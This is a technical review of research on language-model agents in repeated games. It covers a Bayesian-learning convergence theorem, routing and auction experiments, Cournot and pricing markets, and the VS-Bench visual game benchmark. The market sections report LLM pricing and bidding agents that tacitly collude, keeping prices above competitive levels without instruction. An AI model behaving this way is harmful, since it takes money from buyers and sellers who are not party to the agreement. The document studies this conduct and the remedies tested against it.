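Bayesian learning accounts for the opponent's reactions because the player tries to learn the opponent's whole strategy, including its responses to moves not yet made. According to Kang, Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose a best response will approach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that predicting well and responding perfectly after every possible history can be contradictory requirements,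 because the best responses often fall outside the set of strategies that the players can learn. Norman avoided this in 2022 by requiring accurate predictions and good responses only along the actual path of play, though the contradiction remains for one class of games, known as MM*.

Kang adapts Norman's result to language models, which choose with some randomness and do not reliably maximise expected utility. In the argument, each player gives a probability to every strategy the opponent might be using, and updates these probabilities after each round. A strategy is a function from histories to actions, so an opponent that is also learning still has a single strategy throughout, however much its moves change, as long as it starts from fixed initial beliefs and follows fixed rules for updating them and choosing actions.

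The "grain of truth" condition requires that a player not give zero probability to anything that can actually happen. Suppose a player considers only tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and the opponent defects in the first round. This has zero probability under both hypotheses, so the player can't update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, which would require dividing by zero. If the condition holds, the player's predictions of future moves become accurate along the path of play. The player may still never learn which strategy it faces, since tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, look the same as long as nobody defects.

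The third step replaces the maximiser with a sampler. A maximiser would weigh all its hypotheses and choose the plan with the highest expected payoff. Kang's agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and plays a best response to that one alone. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂, … and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, sampling loses at most 1 − Σpᵢ² compared with the maximiser's plan, where 1 − Σpᵢ² is the probability that two independent draws would differ. With beliefs of 90% and 10% the bound is 0.18, and with 99% and 1% it is about 0.02.

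This loss vanishes only if the player's beliefs concentrate on the true strategy or on strategies that would give the player the same payoff for every plan it could follow. Kang has to assume this separately, because accurate prediction does not guarantee it. For example, if both players keep cooperating, a player cannot tell whether its opponent is playing grim trigger or cooperating unconditionally. Its best response is to cooperate in the first case (if the future matters enough) and defect in the second.

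The last condition excludes MM* games. Two payoffs determine whether a game is MM*. The first is the most a player can secure by openly committing to one action, when the others then choose whatever suits them best. The second is the lowest payoff the others could hold the player to if they were trying to hurt it. The game is MM* if the first is lower than the second for every player. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who commits to an action loses, but the opponent cannot push a player who randomises below a draw on average, so the theorem does not apply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of *CoopEval*, committing to defection secures 1 point, which is also the lowest payoff the opponent can impose, so the theorem applies. The regret guarantee does not exclude MM* games.

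If all these conditions hold, then with probability 1 there is a round after which the players' moves stay close to those of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem does not specify the round or the equilibrium. Kang also proves a version for players who must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

### Predicting one move or planning ahead

In a separate pair of theorems, Kang proves that agents that look only one round ahead, as in the "social chain-of-thought" prompt, converge to an equilibrium of the stage game if their predictions become accurate. This excludes equilibria sustained by rewards and punishments in later rounds.

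In Kang's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player −5. An agent that correctly predicts cooperation but considers only the next round defects, because 5 points is more than 3. An agent that makes the same prediction but also counts later rounds cooperates if it believes it faces grim trigger, with a 75% chance of another round each time, because it expects 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 points in total from cooperating and 5 from defecting.

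### The test with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested these claims with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, playing against a copy of itself. The base agent chose an action directly, with the model's usual reasoning switched off. The one-step agent first predicted the opponent's move. The planning agent sampled a strategy for the opponent and responded to it. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

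Besides Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma, there were three games modelled on markets and aid:

- In Promo, two brands each choose a regular price, a promotion or a price war, and the cooperative path has them take turns to run promotions.
- In Samaritan, a helper decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work.
- In Lemons, a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy.

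The first test accepted any joint action that matched either a stage-game equilibrium or the cooperative path. All three agents scored 100% in all five games, except that the base agent scored 0% in Lemons. The test is lenient, since both mutual defection and mutual cooperation pass in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The second test counted only moves on one specified cooperative path. The base and one-step agents scored 0% in every game, and the planning agent scored at least 99.5%. In a third test, the agents no longer saw the payoffs and had to learn them from noisy rewards. The table gives the scores on the cooperative path and the two players' combined payoff per round on that path and in the stage-game equilibrium.

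| Game | Welfare, stage-game equilibrium | Welfare, cooperative path | Planning agent, payoffs known | Planning agent, payoffs unknown | One-step agent, payoffs unknown | Base agent, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 17 | 17 | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 6 | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Promo | 0 | 3 | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Samaritan | 0 | 1 | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
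| Lemons | 0 | 6 | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

A score of 0% does not always mean a loss of welfare. In Battle of the Sexes, the simpler agents failed to follow the specified pattern in the first test, but they coordinated perfectly and so earned the maximum of 17 points between them. A high score also does not mean that everyone gains. In Samaritan, the recipient gets −1 a round on the cooperative path and 0 in the stage-game equilibrium, so the helper's gain is larger than the two players' combined gain. In Promo, the brands earn more by taking turns because they avoid running promotions at the same time, but the payoffs leave out the shoppers who would have benefited from simultaneous promotions.

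### What the prompt and the program contributed

Kang designed the second and third tests to reduce "equilibrium-selection frictions", the difficulty of settling on one of many possible equilibria. The prompt described the cooperative strategy and told the model to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it. All three agents received this hint, so the hint alone doesn't explain why only the planning agent succeeded.

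The planning agent also had the advantage that Qwen only had to name the opponent's strategy from a list, which it could do by repeating the name in the hint. Ordinary code then simulated each of the player's own possible strategies against that strategy and played the next move of whichever earned the most in total. The near-perfect scores show that Qwen and the code together can carry out an equilibrium that both sides already expect, and Kang describes the test in similar terms. The scores are weak evidence that Qwen can work out such an equilibrium on its own.

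Two further comparisons would separate these contributions. The first would replace Qwen with a line of code that always returns the name in the hint. The second would let Qwen reason as it normally does and choose its own moves. The second matters because cooperation does not require planning code. All five models in Pal and colleagues' study cooperated throughout without a hint or a planner when they expected at least ten rounds.

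To prove that beliefs will concentrate as the theorem requires, Kang uses lists of eight strategies. The list for the Prisoner's Dilemma contains grim trigger, constant defection and six fixed cycles of cooperation and defection. Four rounds of mutual cooperation are inconsistent with every strategy on it except grim trigger. The list omits unconditional cooperation because cooperative play could never rule it out. Yet that hypothesis is the one that puts cooperation at risk, since an agent that gave it a 10% chance would sample it in about one round in ten and defect. Against a real grim-trigger player, the first such defection would end cooperation for good.

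The theorem also requires the opponent's true strategy to be on the player's list. In these runs the opponent is another planning agent, which names a label, simulates and chooses, and no entry on the list describes that strategy. The mismatch does no harm in self-play because two copies with matching hints behave like the strategy they expect of each other. It could do harm between models from different companies, which would have different lists and expectations.

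Without a hint, the outcome depends on the players' initial beliefs. Two planning agents that both expect constant defection will defect, see their expectation confirmed and keep defecting. This is a Nash equilibrium, so it satisfies the theorem's guarantee. By the folk theorem, there are also equilibria with almost any level of welfare between constant defection and full cooperation.

### Do models update and act on their beliefs?

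The theorem also assumes that a model learns from the history roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes and then acts on what it has learned. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports problems with both in games where players lack some information about each other. Beliefs decoded from the models' internal activity matched the opponent's strategy more accurately than the models' answers when asked about it. But these beliefs became less consistent over repeated interaction and gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds. The models also did not reliably use them to choose actions.

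Under Bayes' rule, a round's weight depends on how well it separates the hypotheses, not on when it happened, so this bias violates the assumption about updating. Kang also departs from the rule by prompting the model to give recent rounds more weight. The planning agent relies on the strategy that the model names, so it depends on stated beliefs, which were the less accurate kind in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. Unlike the games in that paper, Kang's make every move and its history public, so the errors may be smaller in his setting, but nobody has measured them there.

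Models sometimes fail to act on their beliefs in other games too. In Huynh and colleagues' catastrophe game, several models could say which choice would earn more but did not pay accordingly. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, describe a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, reasoned correctly that it should fold and then raised. Larger models matched their actions to their reasoning more often, but none always did. Fine-tuning on expert play, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards based on regret, made the models' explanations sound more expert but did not make their play accurate enough. Dai and colleagues got the best results by letting the model call a poker solver for the move. Kang's planning agent divides the work in much the same way, so his guarantee fits a model attached to a planning program better than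 a model playing alone.

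## Where play settles in congestion, bandwidth and Cournot games, and who gains

In Kang's game of two brands, the planning agents earned more by avoiding simultaneous promotions, but the payoffs didn't count the effect on shoppers. Experiments on traffic, bandwidth and markets also raise the question of who gains. The equilibrium is bad for everyone in some of these games, while in others it is bad for the players but good for the people they trade with.

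### Eighteen drivers and a new road

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. In the first network, each agent drives from O to D through either L or R. Each route has one stretch with a fixed cost of 210 and another whose cost is 10 times the number of agents on it. In equilibrium, nine agents take each route and each has a total cost of 90 + 210 = 300.

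The second network adds a zero-cost bridge from L to R, which lets a driver use both congestible stretches and avoid both fixed ones. A congestible stretch has a cost of at most 180, reached when all 18 drivers use it, so the bridge route always has the lowest cost for an individual driver. But if everyone takes it, each driver's cost is 180 + 180 = 360. The extra road makes every driver worse off, a result known as Braess's paradox, and makes the game an 18-player social dilemma. The lowest possible average cost in this network, with a few drivers on the bridge, is about 298.

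Goodyear and colleagues varied three features of the game record in the prompt, which gave eight versions:

- a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier replies, or a summary of the results of each round;
- the agent's payoffs or its regrets, meaning here how much more the best route would have paid in that round;
- only the agent's own routes, or also the number of drivers on each route.

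The table shows how many of the 18 drivers took the bridge in an average round. The equilibrium number is 18.

| Information about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, own routes only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets, own routes only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Giving agents summaries, regrets or less information about others each brought play closer to equilibrium, whatever the other two settings were. The average was 14.8 in the earlier human experiment on which Goodyear and colleagues based theirs, and about 14 for two standard no-regret algorithms.

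The regret figures made the agents' task easier, because an agent only had to repeat a route that gave zero regret. The program calculates regret by comparing all the routes, so an agent that takes the bridge always sees a regret of zero, and one that takes any other route sees at least 30.

In the first network, each route averaged close to nine drivers in almost every version, but the split varied widely between rounds. With full transcripts, the emptier route carried only about 15% of the drivers in an average round, compared with about 40% with summaries. A split of 15 to 3 costs drivers 340 on average, and a split of 11 to 7 costs 304. Goodyear and colleagues suggest, from an informal reading of the agents' reasoning, that agents with full transcripts often considered only the latest round. If many similar agents do that, they all switch to the route that was emptier in that round. Agents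 that saw only their own routes also switched less often in both networks.

Moving closer to equilibrium therefore helped drivers in the first network and hurt them in the second. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, low regret can leave everyone worse off. However, in the versions with few drivers on the bridge, route counts varied widely, which looks more like confusion than cooperation.

### Low bids in a bandwidth auction

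The Kelly mechanism divides a resource such as network capacity among bidders in proportion to their bids, and each bidder pays what it bid. Suppose two bidders each value the whole resource at 1 and bid x and y. The first bidder keeps

x/(x + y) − x.

An agent's best bid x against a rival's bid y is where a slightly higher bid would gain exactly as much as it costs, so y/(x + y)² = 1. If both bid x, this becomes 1/(4x) = 1, so each bids 1/4. Each gets half the resource, worth 1/2, and keeps 1/4 after paying. The seller collects 1/2.

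If both bid almost nothing, each still gets half the resource but now keeps nearly all of its value of 1/2, and the seller gets nearly nothing. Each bidder is tempted to raise its bid. When both bid 0.01, each keeps 0.49, but a bidder that raised its bid to 0.09 would get 90% of the resource and keep 0.81. Low bids are thus a form of cooperation between the bidders, which moves money from the seller to them without creating value, because the resource is worth 1 in total either way.

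Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play this auction. When told to maximise profit in the current round, the agents converged to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximise total profit over several rounds, they changed their moves only slowly, and the outcome depended on their opening moves. With a third prompt, two agents bid far below the equilibrium and ended up close to the bidders' joint optimum.

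In the third prompt, Yao and colleagues explained that if all bidders lower their bids by the same factor, their shares stay the same and their costs fall. They gave the goal as "Establish a low-bid cooperation state to save money" and told the agent to signal with a bid well below the equilibrium, match low bids and punish exploitation with high ones. Part of the cooperation was therefore instructed. In the abstract, they attribute it to "multi-round prompts and non-zero-sum context", but the plain multi-round prompt had not reliably produced it. The experiment is good evidence that Gemini can carry out such a strategy without communicating, but weak evidence that it would choose one unprompted.

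The agents did have to apply the advice. In one game the equilibrium bid was 0.5, which left each bidder with a payoff of 0.5 after paying its bid. One agent then bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2. The lower bidder calculated that its payoff was 0.57 even though it received a third of the resource, and it stayed at 0.1 to invite the other to match it. The seller's revenue fell to 0.3, from 1 at equilibrium.

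Yao and colleagues describe the end point as the "social welfare solution" and cite a result that selfish bidding in this auction can waste up to a quarter of the achievable value. That waste occurs when too much of the resource goes to bidders who value it less. Lowering all bids by the same factor leaves every share unchanged, so it cannot recover the lost value. Social welfare rises in their results because they measure it as the sum of the bidders' profits alone.

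### How concern for others changes between rounds

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In the two-firm version that Yao and colleagues analyse round by round, each firm earns 15 minus total output on every unit. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 units and earns 25. Their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75 units and earns 28.1.

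Yao and colleagues model an agent as if it maximised

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σ π̂ⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where both sums run over the other players. Here πᵢ is the agent's own profit, π̂ⱼ its estimate of another player's profit, and xᵢ its output. The weight θ measures concern for the others' profits, and γ measures how strongly the agent avoids producing a different amount from them. If both weights are zero, the agent is selfish. If θ is 1 for both firms, they choose the joint optimum. With γ at zero, a firm's output reveals its θ:

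θ₁ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂.

Both agents started at an output of 5, so θ, which measures concern for the other firm, was zero. In round 2 the first agent cut its output to 4 while the second stayed at 5, giving θ₁ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. The first agent then cut further and the second followed, and by round 5 both produced 3.75, with θ at 1. In round 6 Yao and colleagues made the second firm overproduce. The first agent responded with 5, slightly more than its most profitable reply, which counts in the model as zero concern plus some punishment. It returned to 3.75 once the other firm cut back. In a test of the endgame, an agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9 and played selfishly in the last round.

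Yao and colleagues then propose a rule for how θ changes:

next θ = (observability) × (fraction of rounds left) × exp(−λE).

Observability is 1 if the agent can see each player's moves and close to zero if it sees only the total. E is how far the other firm's output exceeded the cooperative level, and λ sets how strongly the agent reacts to that excess. The other weight, γ, grows when the other firm overproduces and shrinks when it makes amends. γ drops to zero before the last round, or if matching the other firm becomes too costly.

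This model describes the moves better than it explains them. Each round provides only one move from which to infer both θ and γ, so Yao and colleagues have to fix one to calculate the other. The rule also limits θ to the fraction of rounds left. In a ten-round game, that is at most 0.6 by round 5, but the fitted value was already 1 by then. The only Cournot prompt they print is the plain multi-round one, and they do not say whether this run included strategic advice.

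In larger groups, the agents cooperated if they could see everyone's moves but behaved erratically if they saw only the total. Since the total is enough to calculate the price, Yao and colleagues infer that the models have a built-in notion of fairness. A simpler explanation is that the agents that saw only the total also did not know how many players there were, so they could not work out an equal share of the joint optimum.

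### What the buyers lose

The sum of the firms' profits in a Cournot market leaves out what buyers gain. For example, suppose two firms have no production costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If one firm produces q, the other's best reply is to produce (12 − q)/2, so in equilibrium each produces 4. The price is then 4, and the firms earn 32 in total. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, is ½ × 8 × 8 = 32.

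If each firm cuts its output to 3, the price rises to 6 and joint profits rise to 36. Consumer surplus falls to ½ × 6 × 6 = 18. The firms gain 4 and the buyers lose 14, so total surplus falls by 10. This is the value to buyers of the two units no longer produced, which would have cost nothing to make.

The table compares the three games. In the congestion game, each driver's payoff is 400 minus their travel cost, and "cooperation" means an even split without the bridge.

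| Game | Players: equilibrium | Players: cooperation | Others: equilibrium | Others: cooperation | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads with the bridge | 720 | 1,800 | – | – | +1,080 |
| Kelly auction | 1/2 | nearly 1 | 1/2 (seller) | nearly 0 | 0 |
| Cournot market | 32 | 36 | 32 (buyers) | 18 | −10 |

Cooperation raises the players' welfare in every row, but it raises total welfare only on the roads.

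### Sellers that keep prices high without instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that language models collude when the prompt gives them no strategy. Two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds, each setting its own price. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the previous 100 rounds. The agents could write notes to themselves but could not communicate with each other. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is 1.92.

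Fish and colleagues ran two prompts 21 times each. They ended the first with the advice that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged experiments and wrote that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Even with the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. The first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the maximum. When they repeated the first prompt in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, the average price was 1.79.

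To see why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound finished games and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, while one about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so losing them cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The agents also weakly followed each other's price changes. With the first prompt, a cut of 0.10 by one seller was associated with a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next round. This is consistent with punishment, though such a mild response might not deter undercutting.

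They also ran an auction in which two bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should drive bids up to the full value. Bidders told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits each kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for bidders told that higher bids win more often. As in the Kelly auction, the bidders' gain came from the seller.

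Language models restrict output in Cournot markets too. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), agents chose both how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their own costs. They produced less than the Nash quantity, and prices rose well above the Nash price. (The peak was 200% above it according to the abstract, but 200% of it according to the main text.) Poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because the same models did well against opponents that played fixed equilibrium strategies or best replies, and their investment decisions were closer to optimal than their output decisions. Making only the few largest firms play best replies was enough to restore competitive prices.

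### When high prices break down

The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025, to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the Nash level. Among the remedies Garra tested, a warning in the prompt reduced the overpricing, and charging sellers expected damages that grew with the overcharge brought prices close to the Nash level. Adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered prices the most.

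Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, mostly used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. Two patient sellers, meaning agents told to value long-run profit, priced 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one valued only current profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. Three patient sellers priced 36% above the competitive level, but five priced only 3% above it. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made little difference, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

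In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what the sellers saw, much as Goodyear and colleagues did with drivers. Their agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025. In a market like Fish and colleagues', agents that saw a full record of both sellers' past prices priced at about the monopoly level. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the record with a summary roughly halved the gap between their prices and the Nash price. The gap shrank to 13% of its full size when the experiment combined both changes and had each agent choose a probability for every price only once every 50 rounds. Choosing probabilities instead of a single price made no difference on its own. Bichler and colleagues ran each version five times and caution that individual runs varied widely.

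Summaries and less information about others thus moved play towards equilibrium in both studies, with opposite effects on welfare. Equilibrium left every driver worse off when there was a bridge, but it helped buyers in the market with sellers. In a second market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers, buyers kept 15% of the total surplus when sellers had full records and 95% when sellers had summaries without the rival's prices. Total surplus in this market is fixed, so high prices only transfer money from buyers to sellers. In the first market, high prices also drove some buyers away, and total welfare was 12.9% below its Nash equilibrium level, compared with 0.8% below under the most competitive version.

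In the identical-products market with many possible prices, low external regret allows coarse correlated equilibria with high prices. Low swap regret rules out such high prices, because in every correlated equilibrium each firm earns at most the margin of a single price step. The language models are not guaranteed to have low regret of either kind.

Hiding prices from a rival seller does not always protect buyers. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that had a full record with one that had only a summary and could not see its rival's price. The first repeatedly returned to the price ceiling of 0.36. The second learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and raised its price too, usually staying just below the first. Late in the game, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.26, against a unit cost of 0.10, although this comes from a single run.

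## Ten games with visual input in the VS-Bench study

In the traffic and market experiments, replacing a full record with a summary changed where play settled. Using a picture changes the format further, because the model has to work out the state of the game from the image before choosing a move. In *VS-BENCH*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen vision-language models, which accept both images and text, on games with visual input. They released the benchmark with eight games in 2025 and extended it to ten for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

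### The games

The games are partially observed Markov games, in which each player receives an observation that may leave out part of the state. Here the observation is an image with some text. Only Hanabi and Kuhn Poker hide part of the state from the players.

- **Cooperative games**, where the players share one reward: Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own; Overcooked, in which two chefs make soup; and Knights Archers Zombies, in which two fighters hold off zombies.
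- **Competitive games:** Breakthrough, a race between pawns on a chessboard; Kuhn Poker, which uses three cards; Atari Pong; and a chase in which a blocker keeps a charger away from a target.
- **Mixed-motive games**, where the players' interests partly conflict: Coin Dilemma, Monster Hunt and Battle of the Colors, all on a grid of five by five cells.

### Three measures

The first measure is recognition. The model lists what a screenshot contains, such as the content of each cell, and its score is the share it gets right.

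The second is predicting the other player's next action in 400 recorded situations per game. The recorded players are people in Overcooked, other models in Pong and scripted strategies in the mixed-motive games. Random guesses are right 23.0% of the time on average, ranging from 4.2% in Breakthrough to 50% in Kuhn Poker. A perfect score isn't feasible in Kuhn Poker because the recorded players follow equilibrium strategies, under which they sometimes choose at random.

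The third is the normalised return, which places a model's average payoff R on a scale where random play scores 0 and an "oracle" scores 100:

score = 100 × (R − R_random) / (R_oracle − R_random).

In Monster Hunt, for example, random play earns −20.2 points, the oracle 176.2 and OpenAI's o3 27.0, so o3's normalized score is 100 × 47.2/196.4 = 24.0. The oracle is a strong reference player that differs from game to game. It is a search program in Breakthrough, an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn Poker, and a pair of scripted cooperators in each mixed-motive game. Models play the competitive games against conventional programs and the mixed-motive games against copies of themselves.

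### Good recognition, weak play

The table shows overall results for six of the fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. The last three models are open.

| Player | Recognition | Prediction | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.9% | 46.6% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 39.6% | 23.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% | 36.0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.3% | 32.2% | 3.0 |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.1% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
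| Llama 3.2 90B | 67.8% | 26.4% | −6.3 |
| Random play | – | 23.0% | 0 |
| People | – | – | 62.7 |

o3 came first on all three measures, and Llama 3.2 had the lowest recognition score. Four of the fifteen models had returns below random play. The human figure comes from 26 students who received the same observations as the models. They outscored o3 in eight of the ten games, and o3 did better in Kuhn Poker and the chase game.

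The recognition scores are weaker evidence than they look for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the models recognize the images well enough and struggle mainly with strategy. In Coin Dilemma, the grid contains two players and two coins, so at least 21 of its 25 cells are empty. An answer that marked every cell as empty would score at least 84%, and thirteen of the fifteen models scored less than that. Putting an object in the wrong cell usually makes two cells wrong, which lowers the score by 8 points. o3 scored 85.5%, as would a model that misplaced nearly two of the four objects in each picture.

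Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off provides better evidence that recognizing the board accurately was not enough to play well. It had the highest recognition scores in all three mixed-motive games, between 90.8% and 93.1%, but its returns there were between −0.7 and 2.5.

### Replacing the images with text

To measure the effect of the images directly, Xu and colleagues replaced them with text descriptions in Hanabi, Breakthrough and Monster Hunt. They ran this test on 17 models, including two that are not among the main fifteen. (Other systems use separate modules to turn the state into numbers for a text model.) These are the average returns of the eight reasoning models:

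| Game | With images | Text only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 27.8 | 29.3 | +1.5 |
| Breakthrough | 31.3 | 36.9 | +5.6 |
| Monster Hunt | 19.9 | 27.1 | +7.2 |
| All three | 26.3 | 31.1 | +4.8 |

The average rose by about five points but stayed far below the oracle's 100, so reading the image is only part of the difficulty. The nine other models scored close to zero in Hanabi and Breakthrough in either format.

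The average change is small, but some individual changes are large. In Monster Hunt, o3 rose from 24.0 to 45.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 21.5 to 50.4, while two other reasoning models lost more than 10 points each. The image was therefore a serious obstacle for the two strongest models in this game. Many of the other differences could be due to chance, since each model played only 10 or 20 games per format and results varied widely between games. The published figures for o3's return in Breakthrough with images are also inconsistent, at 80 in this test and 65 in the main results.

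The test leaves out Overcooked, Knights Archers Zombies and Pong, where people outscored o3 by more than 50 points and where position and timing matter most. So it cannot show how much of the gap in those games comes from vision. It also has no version with both the image and the full description, which would show whether the models lacked information or were distracted by the image. A text description may also make a game easier because its writer has already picked out the facts that matter.

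Two experiments with 2026 models removed the images without adding a description to replace them, and play got worse. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash command an army in a strategy game, using maps, camera views and a text summary. Without the images, its win rate in duels against a medium-strength program fell from 43% to 20%, with 30 games per condition. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which five crew members try to identify one hidden impostor. When six copies of GPT-5.5 played from a text summary alone, the crew completed its tasks less efficiently (74.8% instead of 78.6%) and games lasted 20.6 time steps instead of 18.2.

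These results are compatible with the VS-Bench results. An image helps when it contains information the text lacks, such as the layout of a map, but a good text description of the same facts is often easier for a model to use.

### Coin Dilemma

In each of the three mixed-motive games, a model plays a copy of itself and its score depends on the average payoff. The score is therefore a rescaled measure of social welfare, and it reflects both skill and willingness to cooperate.

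Coin Dilemma resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. A red and a blue player collect red and blue coins, and each coin gives its collector 1 point. If the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Collecting a coin of one's own colour therefore adds 1 point to the pair's combined score, and collecting one of the other colour subtracts 1. If the players take every coin and half of those they collect are the other player's colour, their combined score is zero, about the same as with random play.

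o3, the best model overall, scored −0.4 here because it collected many coins regardless of colour. InternVL3, an open model with a much lower overall return, left more of the other player's coins alone and scored 5.0.

However, that difference could be due to chance. In raw points, InternVL3 averaged 1.2 and o3 −0.3 over ten games, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 4.9. InternVL3 also scored far below the scripted cooperators, which got 27.9. The highest-scoring model was UI-TARS-1.5, a commercial reasoning model, with 33.1, while people averaged 38.1.

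### Monster Hunt and Battle of the Colors

Monster Hunt is based on the Stag Hunt. Eating an apple earns a player 2 points. A player who meets the monster alone loses 2, but if both players meet it together, each gets 5. The scripted cooperators wait for the monster in the middle of the grid. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so, but cooperation is difficult because each player risks facing the monster alone.

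o3 mostly ate apples, while the open model Qwen2.5-VL preferred to fight the monster with its partner. Qwen2.5-VL scored 19.6, close to o3's 24.0, but its raw payoff had a standard deviation of 50.4 points, against 6.3 for o3. It probably had a few very good games and many poor ones, as one would expect from a risky plan that often fails.

The preference for apples does not match the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro, a reasoning model, preferred to fight the monster, while GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model, preferred apples.

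Battle of the Colors is a spatial version of Battle of the Sexes. If the players meet on the red block, red gets 2 points and blue gets 1, and the payoffs are reversed on the blue block. In this game, no open model scored above 1.5, while o3 scored 16.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 33.8, partly because it would meet on the block that favoured the other player.

The models only played copies of themselves, so these scores don't show what would happen if a cooperative model played against a selfish one. In Coin Dilemma, a player that leaves the other's coins alone has no protection against one that takes every coin.

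### Selfish and cooperative personas

Xu and colleagues then gave o3 and two other models a selfish or a cooperative persona, as others have done in text games. The table gives o3's average payoff in raw points.

| Game | Random play | Selfish persona | No persona | Cooperative persona | Scripted cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Dilemma | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 11.2 | 27.9 |
| Monster Hunt | −20.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 54.3 | 176.2 |
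| Battle of the Colors | 0.3 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 59.7 |

In the first two games, o3 earned almost the same with the selfish persona as with no persona, which fits the description of its ordinary play as self-interested. The cooperative persona doubled its payoff in Monster Hunt and raised it from about zero to 11.2 in Coin Dilemma, far above the 1.2 earned by the open model InternVL3. o3 was therefore skilled enough to outscore InternVL3, and its ordinary play fell short only because it did not aim to cooperate or had no plan for doing so.

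The prompts combined a disposition with a plan, so they do not separate the effects of the two. In Monster Hunt, the cooperative prompt included instructions for o3 to go to the bottom-left corner, wait for the other player and let the monster come. In Battle of the Colors, the selfish prompt directed each player to the block of its own colour, so two copies following it would never meet. A prompt that contained only an instruction to care about the other player's score would be a better test of disposition.

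Even with a cooperative plan in the prompt, o3 fell well short of the scripted cooperators. On the normalised scale, it scored about 41 in Coin Dilemma (people scored 38), 38 in Monster Hunt (people scored 66) and 22 in Battle of the Colors (people scored 82). In Monster Hunt and Battle of the Colors, much of the gap must come from how o3 carried out the plan. The cooperative prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's payoff in Battle of the Colors from 20.4 points to 14.7.

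### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published VS-Bench scores for models released after the original tests. The *VS-Bench* website still shows the first version, in which o4-mini led fourteen models with a return of 24.3. Similar benchmarks cover models from 2026, but their scores are not on the same scale as those from VS-Bench.

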